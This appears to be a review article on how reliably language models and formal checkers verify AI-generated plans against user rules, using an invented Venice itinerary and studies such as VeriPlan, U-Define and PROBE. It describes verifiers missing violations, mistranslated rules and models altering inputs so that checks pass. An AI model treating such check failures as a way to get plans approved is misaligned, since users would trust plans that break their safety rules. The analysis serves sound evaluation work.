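# How Reliably Language Models Check Plans Against Explicit Rules, and What Missed Violations Do to User Trust

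## How a rule in plain language becomes a verdict on a plan

Plan verification is the task of deciding whether a proposed course of action obeys a set of rules. Software has done this for decades in fields such as logistics and manufacturing, where specialists write both the plan and the rules in a formal language. People now also ask language models for itineraries, schedules and bookings, and they state the rules in ordinary sentences. A model writes the plan, and often another model decides whether it is acceptable. A rule can be misinterpreted or lost at several points in this process, and a user who sees a plan marked "valid" cannot easily tell whether that happened.

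A plan here is an ordered list of steps that an AI system produces, such as an itinerary, a schedule or a sequence of tool calls (commands that the system sends to other software). *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines it more briefly as a finite sequence of actions. A hard rule is an explicit requirement that the plan must never break. A soft preference is something the plan should satisfy if it can, but the plan is still valid if it doesn't. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a planning system for ordinary users, gives the example of a dinner for someone with a gluten sensitivity. Accommodating the sensitivity is a strict rule, while the choice between spaghetti and penne is a matter of taste. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system by some of the same researchers, which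 rejects a plan that breaks a hard rule but only notifies the user if the plan breaks a soft one.

The verifier decides whether the plan obeys the rules. A language model that gives the verdict itself is an LLM verifier. A sound verifier is a program that never approves a plan that breaks the rules as formally stated, though the formal statement may not be what the user meant.

### An invented example

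Suppose a family is spending a day in Venice. The family and its plan are invented, though the first two rules adapt a holiday scenario from U-Define. The parents type in three hard rules:

- R1: children wear flotation devices before any swim.
- R2: medication after every meal and before the next one.
- R3: spend at most €400.

They add one soft preference, a relaxed pace. The assistant returns a plan with seven steps.

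| Step | Cost | Total so far | Meal? | Medication taken? | Swim? | Flotation device on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Breakfast | €40 | €40 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2. Medication | – | €40 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3. Museum | €90 | €130 | no | no | no | no |
| 4. Lunch | €80 | €210 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5. Lagoon swim | €100 | €310 | no | no | yes | no |
| 6. Dinner | €120 | €430 | yes | no | no | no |
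| 7. Medication | – | €430 | no | yes | no | no |

The plan reads pleasantly but breaks all three rules, each in a different way. It breaks R1 because it leaves out a step, putting flotation devices on the children. It breaks R2 because its steps are in the wrong order, with no dose between lunch and dinner. It breaks R3 because its steps together cost €430, though no single step is at fault. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping assistant that fails in this third way, adding individually acceptable items to a basket until the total passes a $200 limit.

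### From the sentence to the verdict

The parents' rule becomes a verdict in five steps. The parents state the rule, the system interprets it, the plan is put into a form the verifier can use, the verifier checks the plan against the rule, and the interface shows the result.

Interpreting a rule means deciding what its words refer to. For R2, the system has to determine which steps count as meals (is an ice cream a meal?) and which count as taking medication. "Is a meal" and "is taking medication" are predicates, which are named properties that a step either has or lacks. The yes/no columns of the table are also predicates, and filling them in is one way to represent the plan.

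Rules about order need something more. The usual tool is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs; temporal logics of this family underlie 13 of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed. LTL adds four operators to ordinary logic:

- Always: `G p` holds if p is true at the current step and every later one.
- Eventually: `F p` holds if p is true at the current step or at some later one.
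- Next: `X p` holds if p is true at the step that follows.
- Until: `p U q` holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true at every step before that.

Temporal operators are fairly easy to put into English. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of planning puzzles with temporal rules, expresses "always" as a condition that "must hold in every state" and "eventually" as one that must hold in at least one state.

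With these operators, R2 becomes `G(meal → X(¬meal U medication))`, meaning that whenever there is a meal, from the next step on there is no further meal until someone takes the medication. R1 can be written as `G(X swim → flotation_on)`, meaning that if the next step is a swim, the devices are already on. This formula doesn't catch a swim in the first step, so that case needs another clause. R3 is harder to express because LTL cannot add. The solution is to keep a running total alongside each step, treat "the total is at most 400" as a predicate, and require `G(total ≤ 400)`.

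Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end, but a holiday does end, so Dantas and colleagues use a version for finite sequences, in which "next" is false at the last step. If the plan stopped at dinner, R2 would correctly fail there too.

The check is now mechanical. Step 4 is a meal, so a dose must come before any other meal. Step 5 is a swim and step 6 is dinner, so the formula is false.

Systems present the verdict to users in different ways. U-Define translates hard rules into formulas and leaves soft preferences to a language model. It shows the user a list of broken hard rules and, for the preferences, a rating of one to five stars with an explanation. It also generates three candidate plans and ranks those with the fewest hard-rule violations first. A violation that the verifier misses is left off the list and can also move the plan up the ranking.

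### Three designs for the verifier

The easiest method is to give a language model the rules and the plan and ask for a verdict. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati tested this with GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023). Their prompt described the permitted actions, the problem and the proposed plan, and the model replied with a judgement and its reasons. Nobody has to formalise the rules or the plan, and the same prompt can cover "at most €400" and "a relaxed pace". The drawback is that the verdict is only as reliable as the model. Dantas and colleagues class language models used this way as heuristic methods, which scale well but carry no formal guarantee of soundness.

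In the translate-then-check design, a language model turns the rule and the plan into formal objects, and a program compares them. The program is often a model checker, which tests exhaustively whether a formal model satisfies a formula. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes each plan as a system of states. Every fact becomes a true/false variable, and the opening situation sets the starting values. Each action becomes a transition that can occur only if its preconditions hold, and a counter called `stage` keeps the actions in order. The language model also writes the desired outcome as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), typically `F(goal)`, which means that the goal is eventually reached. The checker then looks for a counterexample, which is a path that begins in a permitted starting state, follows only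 permitted transitions, and makes the formula false.

Plans can also branch, and then the program has to cover every branch. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for assistants that call tools, gives the example of an airline assistant that plans to look up a reservation, confirm that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. The airline's policy also requires a check that no flight on the reservation has already flown. Because the plan omits this check, the verifier rejects it before the assistant calls any tools. A language model drafts Soteria's formal rules from the policy document, but people then check the policy clause by clause to confirm that each enforceable rule on actions that change records has a formal counterpart.

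That human pass guards against mistranslated rules. Suppose a translator had rendered R2 as `G(meal → F medication)`, which means "after every meal there is eventually a dose". The Venice plan satisfies this formula because the dose at step 7 comes after all three meals. A sound checker would therefore approve the plan, even though the dose required for lunch is missing.

The model can also alter the plan when passing it to a checking program. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a system in which a model writes a small checking program for each rule that code can decide. With GPT-4.1 as the model, the system wrongly approved 23 of the 820 texts in their test. All 23 errors occurred because the model altered the text when passing it to the checking program, and the altered version happened to obey the instruction.

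The formal route is not always more accurate than asking a model directly. On a simplified set of planning problems, Ramani and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time when it judged plans directly. When GPT-5 translated and a model checker decided, accuracy was 95.9%, excluding the 6.9% of cases where the translation would not parse. The formal route does produce an explicit model and formula that a person can inspect, though the researchers noticed that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan.

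The remaining design uses only hand-written code. VAL, a long-established plan validator, is the usual reference point. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) describes checking a plan of this kind by following the actions in order, confirming that each one's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and seeing whether the final state meets the goal. Some verifiers are very short. The paper's verifier for colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour is a single loop over the connections. A programmer could write R3 in a line or two. But someone has to write code for every kind of rule in advance, and it will not help with a rule that a parent thinks of on the morning of the trip. Free-text plans also need converting before the code can run. Mantenoglou and colleagues match any badly formatted step to the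 permitted action with the closest spelling, which is sensible for a puzzle but would be riskier for a prescription.

The boundary between code and translation is becoming harder to draw. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) used the checking code that came with travel and scheduling benchmarks to send faulty plans back to the model. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote the checkers instead, they worked as well as the originals after small fixes to syntax and function calls. If a person reviews that code once and the system then reuses it, it is hard to say whether the design is code or translation, and the distinction probably doesn't matter.

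Many systems combine the designs and divide the work by how strict each rule is. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes sound programs for hard constraints and allows language models to judge soft ones such as style; any guarantee comes from the programs alone. This works for the Venice family, whose hard rules are countable and whose soft preference is vague, but it need not work in general. Su and colleagues sort rules by how one can check them, separating those that code can decide (a word count) from those that need a judgement about meaning (a positive tone). Rules of either kind can be hard or soft. For example, "Nothing that would frighten a four-year-old" may be a hard rule, but no formula can decide whether a plan follows it.

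### The four outcomes, and a warning about names

A plan either obeys or breaks a given rule, and the verifier either reports a violation or does not. *PROBE* (2026), a study of tool-using assistants, includes counts for all four combinations. Two of its researchers labelled cases by hand against four written policies, and their labels on 207 cases where they agreed served as the standard for an LLM judge.

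| | Judge reports a violation | Judge reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | detected violation: 38 | missed violation: 4 |
| Rule obeyed | false alarm: 121 | correct clearance: 44 |

The judge flagged 38 of the 42 real violations, a detection rate of about 90%. It did so by flagging nearly everything, and three quarters of its flags were wrong.

The counts also depend on the unit scored. *PROBE* scores each policy separately, whereas Valmeekam and colleagues score one verdict per plan. If a verifier reported only the overspending in the Venice plan, Valmeekam and colleagues' method would mark it correct, because the plan is invalid. *PROBE*'s method would record two of the three violations as missed, including the one that could lead to a child drowning.

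"False positive" and "false negative" can mean opposite things in different papers, because a false positive is a wrong "yes" and researchers disagree about which question the verifier is answering. Valmeekam and colleagues ask whether the plan is valid, so their false positive is an invalid plan that the verifier approved; GPT-4 approved 38 of 45 invalid plans. Su and colleagues follow the same convention, as do Stechly and colleagues, who use "false negative" for a valid solution that the verifier rejected. Researchers who look for violations or bugs usually use the terms the other way round. In *PROBE*, the 121 false positives are false alarms, and Wen and colleagues use "false negatives" for violations that their detector missed. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), which concerns computer programs rather than plans, reports 1,069 false negatives, where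 a model passed a program that violated the stated property, and 148 false positives. GPT-4 in 2023 and the models in that study were both too lenient, but the resulting errors are called false positives in the first case and false negatives in the second.

From here on, a missed violation is a broken rule that the verifier does not report, and a false alarm is a report of a violation where the plan obeys the rule, even if the original researchers used other terms.

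"Recall" needs the same care, because it means the share of "positives" that the verifier finds, and the positives can be the compliant texts. Su and colleagues report a recall of 99.5% for GPT-4.1 as a direct judge of whether texts follow their instructions, which is the share of compliant texts it accepted. It also approved 347 of the 429 texts that broke an instruction, so its detection rate was about 19%.

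## Rules misread when they are translated into a checkable form

When a language model translates both the rule and the plan, even a sound model checker can approve a plan that breaks the rule the user had in mind. VeriPlan and U-Define depend on such translations, and in both, the user confirms each rule in plain English before the check begins.

### How VeriPlan and U-Define translate a rule

In VeriPlan, the user describes the task and its rules in a single prompt. GPT-4 drafts a plan from the prompt while another GPT-4 agent picks out the rules and assigns each one to a category, such as fixed time blocks, sequential order or conditional constraints. Each category has ready-made LTL patterns, and the model fills one in with predicates from the user's sentence. For example, a rule that the cheesecake must be served at some point after baking becomes `G(bakingCheesecake → F servingCheesecake)`.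 Another call to the model then rewrites the formula in the input language of PRISM, an established model checker.

VeriPlan then turns the formula back into English and shows it next to a checkbox. Ticking the box confirms the rule. If the translation is wrong, the user can explain the problem and ask for another. A slider sets how strict each confirmed rule is. In each round, VeriPlan checks a sample of the rules, and rules with lower settings are less likely to be included, so a rule set to 70% can go unchecked.

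The plan needs translating too. GPT-4 converts it into a PRISM model, in which each step is a state and each predicate is a variable that is true or false in that state. PRISM checks the states for violations. VeriPlan reports any broken rules to the user and to the planner, which gets three attempts in total.

U-Define does not use the patterns. The user types each hard rule as a free sentence, and LLaMA 7B, a small model from 2023, translates it directly into an LTL formula. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model on synthetic pairs of sentences and formulas, and also put some human-written translations in its prompt. GPT-4 handles the PRISM syntax and converts the plan. A user who dislikes the English version of a rule deletes the rule and types it again. Users confirm all the hard rules before U-Define generates any plans, so they cannot see how the plan will look in PRISM when they confirm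 a rule.

### What U-Define's component test measured

Lee and colleagues tested the rule translator on 36 hard rules that participants in their user study had written, twelve from each of three scenarios (a family holiday, a wedding and a dinner party). The first author wrote a reference formula for each rule, and a senior author reviewed it. The team warns that these references reflect their own interpretation of the rules and are not a ground truth.

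Their score is based on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. On average, the model's formulas were 83.12% similar to the references. The first author also sorted the errors by type:

| Error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predicate | 13 | `mom_external_battery_charger` for `mom_takes_battery_charger` |
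| Unnecessary detail in a predicate | 4 | `pack_long_sleeve_shirts_for_air_conditioned_spaces` for `pack_long_sleeve_shirts` |
| Missing logical operator | 4 | `F(snack_given)` for `F(cooking_active ∧ snack_given)` |
| Wrong temporal operator | 0 | – |

If each of these errors fell in a different rule, 21 of the 36 formulas contained an error. Lee and colleagues estimate that fixing the 13 wrong predicates would raise the similarity to 94.32%.

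Similarity is a poor guide to whether a formula gives the right verdict, though. The snack formula comes from a rule that the cook must get at least one snack during the cooking. Without `cooking_active`, a plan passes if the cook gets a snack at any time. That formula is only 45% similar to the reference, so the score reflects the error. But if the model had kept both predicates and written "or" instead of "and", the formula would be about 97% similar to the reference, and any plan that involved cooking would pass. Conversely, an oddly named predicate lowers the similarity but doesn't change the verdict if the plan's model uses the same name.

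The model weakened the snack rule by dropping part of what it requires, which leads to missed violations. Dropping part of a rule's trigger instead makes the rule stricter, which leads to false alarms. Suppose R1 from the Venice example (children wear flotation devices before any swim) becomes `G(X(swim ∧ child) → flotation_on)`. Without `child`, the rule would also require flotation devices when the parents swim alone.

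### Working through the medication rule

The test found no errors in temporal operators, but 36 rules is a small sample, and choosing the wrong temporal formula can do a lot of damage. R2, which asks for medication after every meal and before the next one, is an example. Its correct translation is `G(meal → X(¬meal U medication))`, while the weaker `G(meal → F medication)` wrongly approves the Venice plan. VeriPlan's cheesecake pattern produces the weaker formula if the translator overlooks the words "and before the next one". Both formulas make a demand only at the three meals:

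| Meal | `F medication` | `X(¬meal U medication)` |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, breakfast | true: dose at step 2 | true: step 2 is a dose |
| Step 4, lunch | true: dose at step 7 | false: dinner at step 6 comes first |
| Step 6, dinner | true: dose at step 7 | true: step 7 is a dose |

`F` sets no limit on how late the dose may be, so the dose at step 7 counts for lunch as well as for dinner. A week of meals followed by a single dose would also pass.

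The `X` in the stronger formula is easy to leave out, and without it the formula is too strict instead of too weak. `G(meal → (¬meal U medication))` starts checking at the meal instead of at the next step. That step is a meal and not a dose, so the condition fails immediately, and the formula rejects every plan that includes a meal.

### Predicates that the plan never sets

The checker receives separate translations of the rule and the plan, connected only by their predicate names. Suppose R1 is `G(X swim → flotation_on)`, but the plan's model records the lagoon swim as `bathing`. Then `swim` is never true, so the rule never applies and every plan satisfies it, including one that sends children into the water without flotation devices.

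If the mismatch is instead in the other predicate, and the plan's model records flotation devices as `life_jackets_on`, then `flotation_on` is never true. Every plan that includes a swim after the first step then breaks the rule. Users are more likely to notice this error because a careful plan keeps failing, whereas the first error produces the same clean report as a plan that obeys the rule. Some checkers reject a formula that contains an unknown variable, which would also reveal the problem, but not if an earlier stage declares the variable and leaves it false.

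Lee and colleagues propose making the rule translator choose from the predicates in the plan's model. This should fix many mismatched names, but it can fail when a plan breaks a rule by leaving something out. The Venice plan never mentions flotation devices, so a list drawn from that plan might have no predicate for them, and the translator would have nothing suitable to choose.

Converting the plan can also introduce errors. On three plans with 55 steps in total, U-Define's conversion was 97.4% similar to the human version, but Lee and colleagues found three missing or wrong predicates across the three plans. In one case, GPT-4 recorded dicing tomatoes and basil as `prepping_mixing` instead of `chopping_cutting`, so a rule requiring handwashing before any chopping would not have applied to that step.

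A predicate can also stay true for too long. In PRISM, a variable keeps its value until something changes it. Suppose the conversion sets `medication` to true at step 2 and never resets it to false. The stronger version of R2 requires a dose after lunch, but the value left over from breakfast satisfies it. A plan with no dose after lunch therefore passes, even though the formula is correct.

Resetting every predicate after each step doesn't solve the problem either. VeriPlan uses the pattern `G(¬brownMeatballs U mixingMeatballIngredients)` for a rule that no one may cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed. This works if the mixing predicate stays true once the mixing is done. If it goes back to false, the formula is violated when the cook browns the meat, even though the cook mixed the ingredients first. A translator therefore has to work out whether each rule needs a predicate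 for something happening now, such as "someone is taking medication now" in R2, or for something already completed, such as "the mixing has been done" in the meatball pattern.

### Templates that do not match their sentences

Templates should make translation safer, because the model only has to fill in blanks. But the templates have to be right. For the sentence "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM", Lee and colleagues print this formula in their VeriPlan paper:

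`G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty`

By the usual convention, `G` applies only to the bracket that follows it, so the formula means "if every step of the plan takes place at 6 pm on Wednesday, there is eventually a dinner party". Any plan that covers another hour makes the "if" part false and the whole formula true, so a weekly schedule with no dinner party would pass.

Extending the bracket gives `G((Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty)`, which is better but still too weak, because it would accept a party on Thursday or a plan with no entry for Wednesday at six. The formula `F(Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM ∧ dinnerParty)` matches the sentence.

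The printed patterns for tennis lessons and school pickups have the same problem. Other patterns lose part of the sentence. The one for a three-hour writing block leaves out the duration, and the one for playtime after school pickup requires both events but allows them in either order. Another pattern is meant to make a robot keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery dies. It contains a stray "not", so the "until" condition is met whenever the battery is *not* dead, and the robot need not clean at all.

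The table doesn't prove that VeriPlan approved bad schedules, because the code it sent to PRISM may have placed the brackets differently from the printed versions. However, VeriPlan gives its templates to GPT-4 as a guide, and GPT-4 could either copy a mistake or correct it. The VeriPlan study measured users' ratings, which don't show how often each happened.

### Rules that need arithmetic, durations or background knowledge

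Some rules are hard or impossible to express in LTL. Lee and colleagues asked six professionals, including an accountant who allocates grant budgets and a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience, to use U-Define for a task from their own work. LTL suited their rules about order, such as painting the walls before installing the toilet, but not many of their other rules. Verification also failed more often than it had with everyday users.

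Budget rules, such as "stay within a $3500 budget", can be misread this way. To check one correctly, as with R3, the Venice family's €400 limit, the plan's model has to keep a running total that includes every price. A translator might instead invent a predicate called `within_budget` and set it to true at every step because no single item costs more than €400, which would let the €430 plan pass.

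Temporal logic can express "at least one faculty speaker" as `F faculty_speaker`, although Lee and colleagues also count this among the rules that need something else. It can express higher minimums too if each speaker has a separate step, but the formulas quickly become clumsy.

Durations are harder to express in LTL because it deals with the order of steps, not their length. It has no direct way to state that permits take a month. A formula could count 30 steps if every step lasted exactly one day, but few plans are that regular. Lee and colleagues suggest formalisms that handle time explicitly. Metric temporal logic, for instance, adds time limits to the operators, so a formula can require something to happen within 30 days.

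Rules can also be misread when the system lacks background knowledge that the user has. One expert, who manages a university programme, wrote "one year" to mean the nine-month academic year, but U-Define translated it as twelve months. A more expressive logic would not have helped, because "twelve months" is a good translation of the words. Four of the six experts said they did not know how much background they needed to give the system.

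Lee and colleagues recommend that systems ask about ambiguous terms and include an indicator that shows users how much of a rule the checker can prove, with the rest labelled as a heuristic check. For the Venice family, that would mean a proof for R2 and perhaps a warning next to R3.

### Translation errors on planning puzzles

U-Define's test compares strings, whereas Ramani and colleagues compared final verdicts with known answers for plans from the PlanBench benchmark. GPT-5 was more accurate when it judged the plans directly than when it translated them for a model checker. The gap was much larger for the older GPT-4o, and its errors were of a different kind. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published precision, recall and verdict shares, and exclude plans that received no verdict.

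| Model and method | Accuracy | No verdict | Invalid plans approved | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 80.4% | 0% | about 3% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, translation | 52.1% | 34.6% | about 40% | 54% |
| GPT-5, direct | 99.6% | 0% | about 0.5% | under 1% |
| GPT-5, translation | 95.9% | 6.9% | about 0.7% | 7% |

When asked directly whether plans were valid, GPT-4o rejected a third of the valid ones but approved few invalid ones. When it instead translated the rules for a sound checker, the checker approved about 40% of the invalid plans for which it could give a verdict. Adding the checker therefore made missed violations far more common. With GPT-5, translation hardly changed the rate of missed violations, and the problems it introduced were mostly false alarms and formal models that would not parse.

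The low miss rate for GPT-5 may not carry over to rules like R1. In this test, the formula usually required only that the plan eventually reach its goal. If a translator leaves out a fact or blocks a permitted action, the goal often becomes unreachable and the checker rejects the plan. When a rule forbids something, leaving out a fact tends to make the checker accept a plan that breaks the rule. If the model omits the swim, for example, the checker finds no swim without flotation devices. The test also provides little evidence about translating rules, since the formula was nearly the same each time.

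Ramani and colleagues leave a full classification of the translation errors to future work. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the models in U-Define are all old by now, so current systems probably translate rules more accurately than they did.

### One rule, several reasonable readings

Better translation will not settle what a vague rule means. Paddling at the edge of the lagoon does not count as a swim under a narrow reading of R1, but it does under a reading based on the rule's purpose, which is to stop children from drowning. A translator has to choose one of these readings when it decides whether `swim` is true at that step.

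*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often five open-weight language models disagreed about whether chatbot responses in real conversations obeyed a rule. The researchers adapted the 56 rules they tested from the principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

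These numbers overstate the problem for a family holiday. Most of the rules are much vaguer than "children wear flotation devices", and a case counts as disagreement if even one model differs from the rest. If five models each gave an odd answer 15% of the time, independently of one another, they would fail to agree in more than half of cases. Still, the models did not differ purely at random. Without instructions on how to interpret a rule, all five leaned towards broad readings overall, but by different amounts, and for a few rules most of them preferred the narrow reading.

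He and colleagues tried two remedies: giving every model the same method of interpretation, such as keeping closely to the wording, and rewording the rules. The first generally reduced disagreement on the five most contested rules, though some methods worked better than others. To test the second, they gave a single model twelve different methods of interpretation and measured how far its verdicts spread, on a scale from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split). One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The new version said that responses must not "promote or condone" them, and the average spread fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

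However, the two versions of the rule mean different things. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it obeys the new one. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended. Their work appeared in 2026 in a *PNAS* special feature. An introduction to that feature, *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), lists as an open question how to refine rules without settling for mere consistency.

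### Can users catch a bad translation?

VeriPlan and U-Define rely on the user to notice when a rule has been mistranslated, and there is some evidence that this helps. All twelve participants in the VeriPlan study said that checking and adjusting the translations gave them a sense of control, and eight found it useful for making sure the rules matched what they wanted. People evidently do recognise some bad translations. When Lee and colleagues removed the option to check and adjust them, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules and they couldn't correct it.

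Neither study measured how many incorrect translations users recognise. That would require showing users a mixture of correct and incorrect translations and counting how many of the incorrect ones they accept. In U-Define, some participants complained about misread rules, but it isn't clear whether they had confirmed those rules first.

Some errors should be easy to spot. If the snack rule is translated back into English as "the cook eventually gets a snack", a careful reader can see that the part about cooking is missing. The error in R2 is harder to spot, because the weak formula might be translated as "medication is taken after every meal", which sounds right to anyone who isn't thinking about where the next meal falls. A language model also writes the English version. If that model is given the user's original sentence, it may put back a condition that the formula lacks, and the user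 will then confirm a rule that the checker never applies.

The rewording experiment also suggests that people can miss changes in a rule's meaning. He and colleagues asked seven people whether the new rules differed substantially in meaning from the old ones, and kept only the revisions that most of them judged substantially unchanged. The torture rule passed, although it had changed from an obligation to oppose something into a ban on endorsing it. Seven people and a handful of rules are not much evidence, but these people had been asked specifically to look for changes in meaning, and a parent planning a holiday would probably be less attentive.

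Other errors cannot show up in the English version. "One year" is translated back as "one year", and a mismatch between `swim` and `bathing` is invisible because the user sees only the rule, not the plan's model. Lee and colleagues suggest showing which predicate each phrase has become, alongside the original sentence, the formula and the English version. This could reveal a missing phrase, and also a mismatched name if the display included the plan's predicates.

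Showing the parents an example plan might work better than a paraphrase. A model checker can search for a plan that satisfies a formula, so it could look for one that the weak version of R2 allows, such as breakfast, lunch, dinner, then one dose of medication. The parents could see, without knowing any logic, that this is not what they asked for.

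## Plans misjudged when a language model is the only verifier

When a language model judges a plan directly, nobody has to translate the rule or the plan into a formula, but the model must work out whether the plan follows the rule, and nothing else catches its mistakes. GPT-4 did this badly in 2023. Newer models often do it well, though the results still depend heavily on the task and on how the prompt describes it.

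### What the model has to work out

Like VAL, the model has to follow the actions in order, check each one's preconditions and then check that the final state meets the goal. The checking program in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) also rejects any plan that contains a badly formed action. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines validity using a function γ, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and is undefined if a precondition fails. A plan is valid if γ is defined at every step and the last state is a goal state.

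Checking the preconditions is the laborious part, because the plan lists only actions and the verifier has to work out the state after each one. For R2 from the Venice example (medication after every meal and before the next one), the verifier has to track whether a dose is due. A dose becomes due at breakfast, is taken at step 2, and becomes due again at lunch. It is still due at dinner, so the plan fails there, but the verifier can't detect this by reading step 6 alone.

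Most of the research uses Blocksworld, in which a hand may lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing sits on top of the block. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript in which a model checks its own plans by writing out the preconditions and new state for every action. The model rejects three faulty plans and approves a fourth, which works.

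The model's record of the state is less accurate than its verdicts. In the first rejection, the model records that block b2 is not on the table, although the plan put it there five steps earlier. In the approval, the model omits the fact that b2 rests on b5 from its list at step 6, then includes it again in the final summary, where the goal requires it. A program that lost this fact would have rejected the plan. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the model tracked the state correctly.

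### Is checking easier than planning?

A program can usually check a plan much more easily than it can find one. If ten actions are available at each of twelve steps, a planner may have to search a large part of the 10¹² possible sequences, while a checker goes through the plan's twelve actions once.

Many researchers applied this reasoning to language models, proposing that a model that plans unreliably could check its own plans, since checking is easier. Valmeekam et al. and Stechly et al. objected that computational complexity describes how much work an algorithm needs, and a language model may not be running the algorithm. If it retrieves something similar to text from its training, the complexity of the problem should make little difference. A model that does follow the algorithm still has to get every step right. With a 2% chance of error at each step, it would complete twelve steps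 correctly only 78% of the time.

Evidence from other fields mostly suggests that models verify solutions more easily than they generate them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the usual finding in a large literature, and *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports it in several fields. However, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better answers did not make it correspondingly better at checking them, whereas training it to check did improve its answers.

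Language models' reported accuracy at validating plans has risen quickly. On the multiple-choice questions in *ACPBench* (2024), a benchmark of seven planning-related tasks, GPT-4o scored 78.4% overall but 52.5% on validating plans, its lowest score on any task. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a harder successor with open-ended questions. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, reasoned in writing and correctly answered 93.1% of the 130 validation questions, but only 6.9% of the questions about which actions can ever become possible.

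Huang and colleagues explain the gap by separating two abilities. The first, checking whether an action is allowed and what it changes, improves with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, exploring the whole space of possible states, barely improves with either. Validating a plan relies mainly on the first ability, because the plan already gives the sequence of actions. This is a better argument than the one from complexity theory for the claim that checking a plan is easier than producing one, and it is consistent with GPT-4 having been bad at both.

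However, yes/no questions can overstate a model's ability. The models Huang and colleagues tested on validation averaged about 71% on yes/no questions, where guessing would score about half, and about 46% on open-ended questions.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write Blocksworld plans and check them in a loop that stopped when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds. Of the 100 final plans, GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid ones and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so 41% of the 92 plans it approved were invalid. With GPT-4 as the checker, the loop solved 55 problems, compared with 40 when GPT-4 had a single attempt and no check, and 88 when the plan validator VAL checked the plans.

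GPT-4 missed 38 of 45 invalid plans, but that count makes it look more lenient than it was, because it covers only final plans and a plan usually became final when GPT-4 approved it. GPT-4 wrote about 348 plans for the 100 problems, so it must have rejected about 248 that never entered the count. If all of those were faulty, it missed only about 13% of the invalid plans it saw. The 41% figure avoids this problem because every approval ended a loop and entered the count. It is also more useful to someone who sees only the approved plans.

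Stechly and colleagues ran a larger test on four tasks. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names, so that putting down a block becomes "succumb" and holding one becomes "pain". The last three columns below give the share of 100 problems solved without a check, with GPT-4 checking its own answers, and with a sound verifier that reported the first error.

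| Task | Faulty answers approved | Valid answers rejected | No check | Self-check | Sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 8% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 missed few faulty answers because it rejected nearly everything. False rejections also harm an automatic loop in which the model revises its answer after each check. GPT-4's first colouring was right for 16 of the 100 graphs, but the self-check rejected most of these, GPT-4 replaced them with worse ones, and the system eventually ran out of rounds. A human reader can respond to a false alarm by checking the answer again, whereas an automatic loop can lose the right answer.

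This failure does not show up in overall accuracy. GPT-4's verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld were 79.6% accurate, but a verifier that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%. On graph colouring, such a verifier would have been more accurate than GPT-4.

Some of GPT-4's verdicts contradicted its own calculations. When Stechly and colleagues gave it only correct Game of 24 expressions, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct. In the planning tasks, its critiques often included made-up precondition failures or omitted real ones.

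A sound verifier never discards a correct answer, so adding one cannot reduce the number of problems solved. Much of the gain comes from making more attempts and reliably recognising a correct answer. Stechly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same prompt up to 25 times, with no feedback, until the sound verifier approved an answer. This solved 72% of the Blocksworld problems and 44% of the colouring problems. They conclude that the content of the feedback matters little. That fits the colouring results but not the Blocksworld results, where naming the first error instead of just saying "wrong" raised the score from 60% to 87%.

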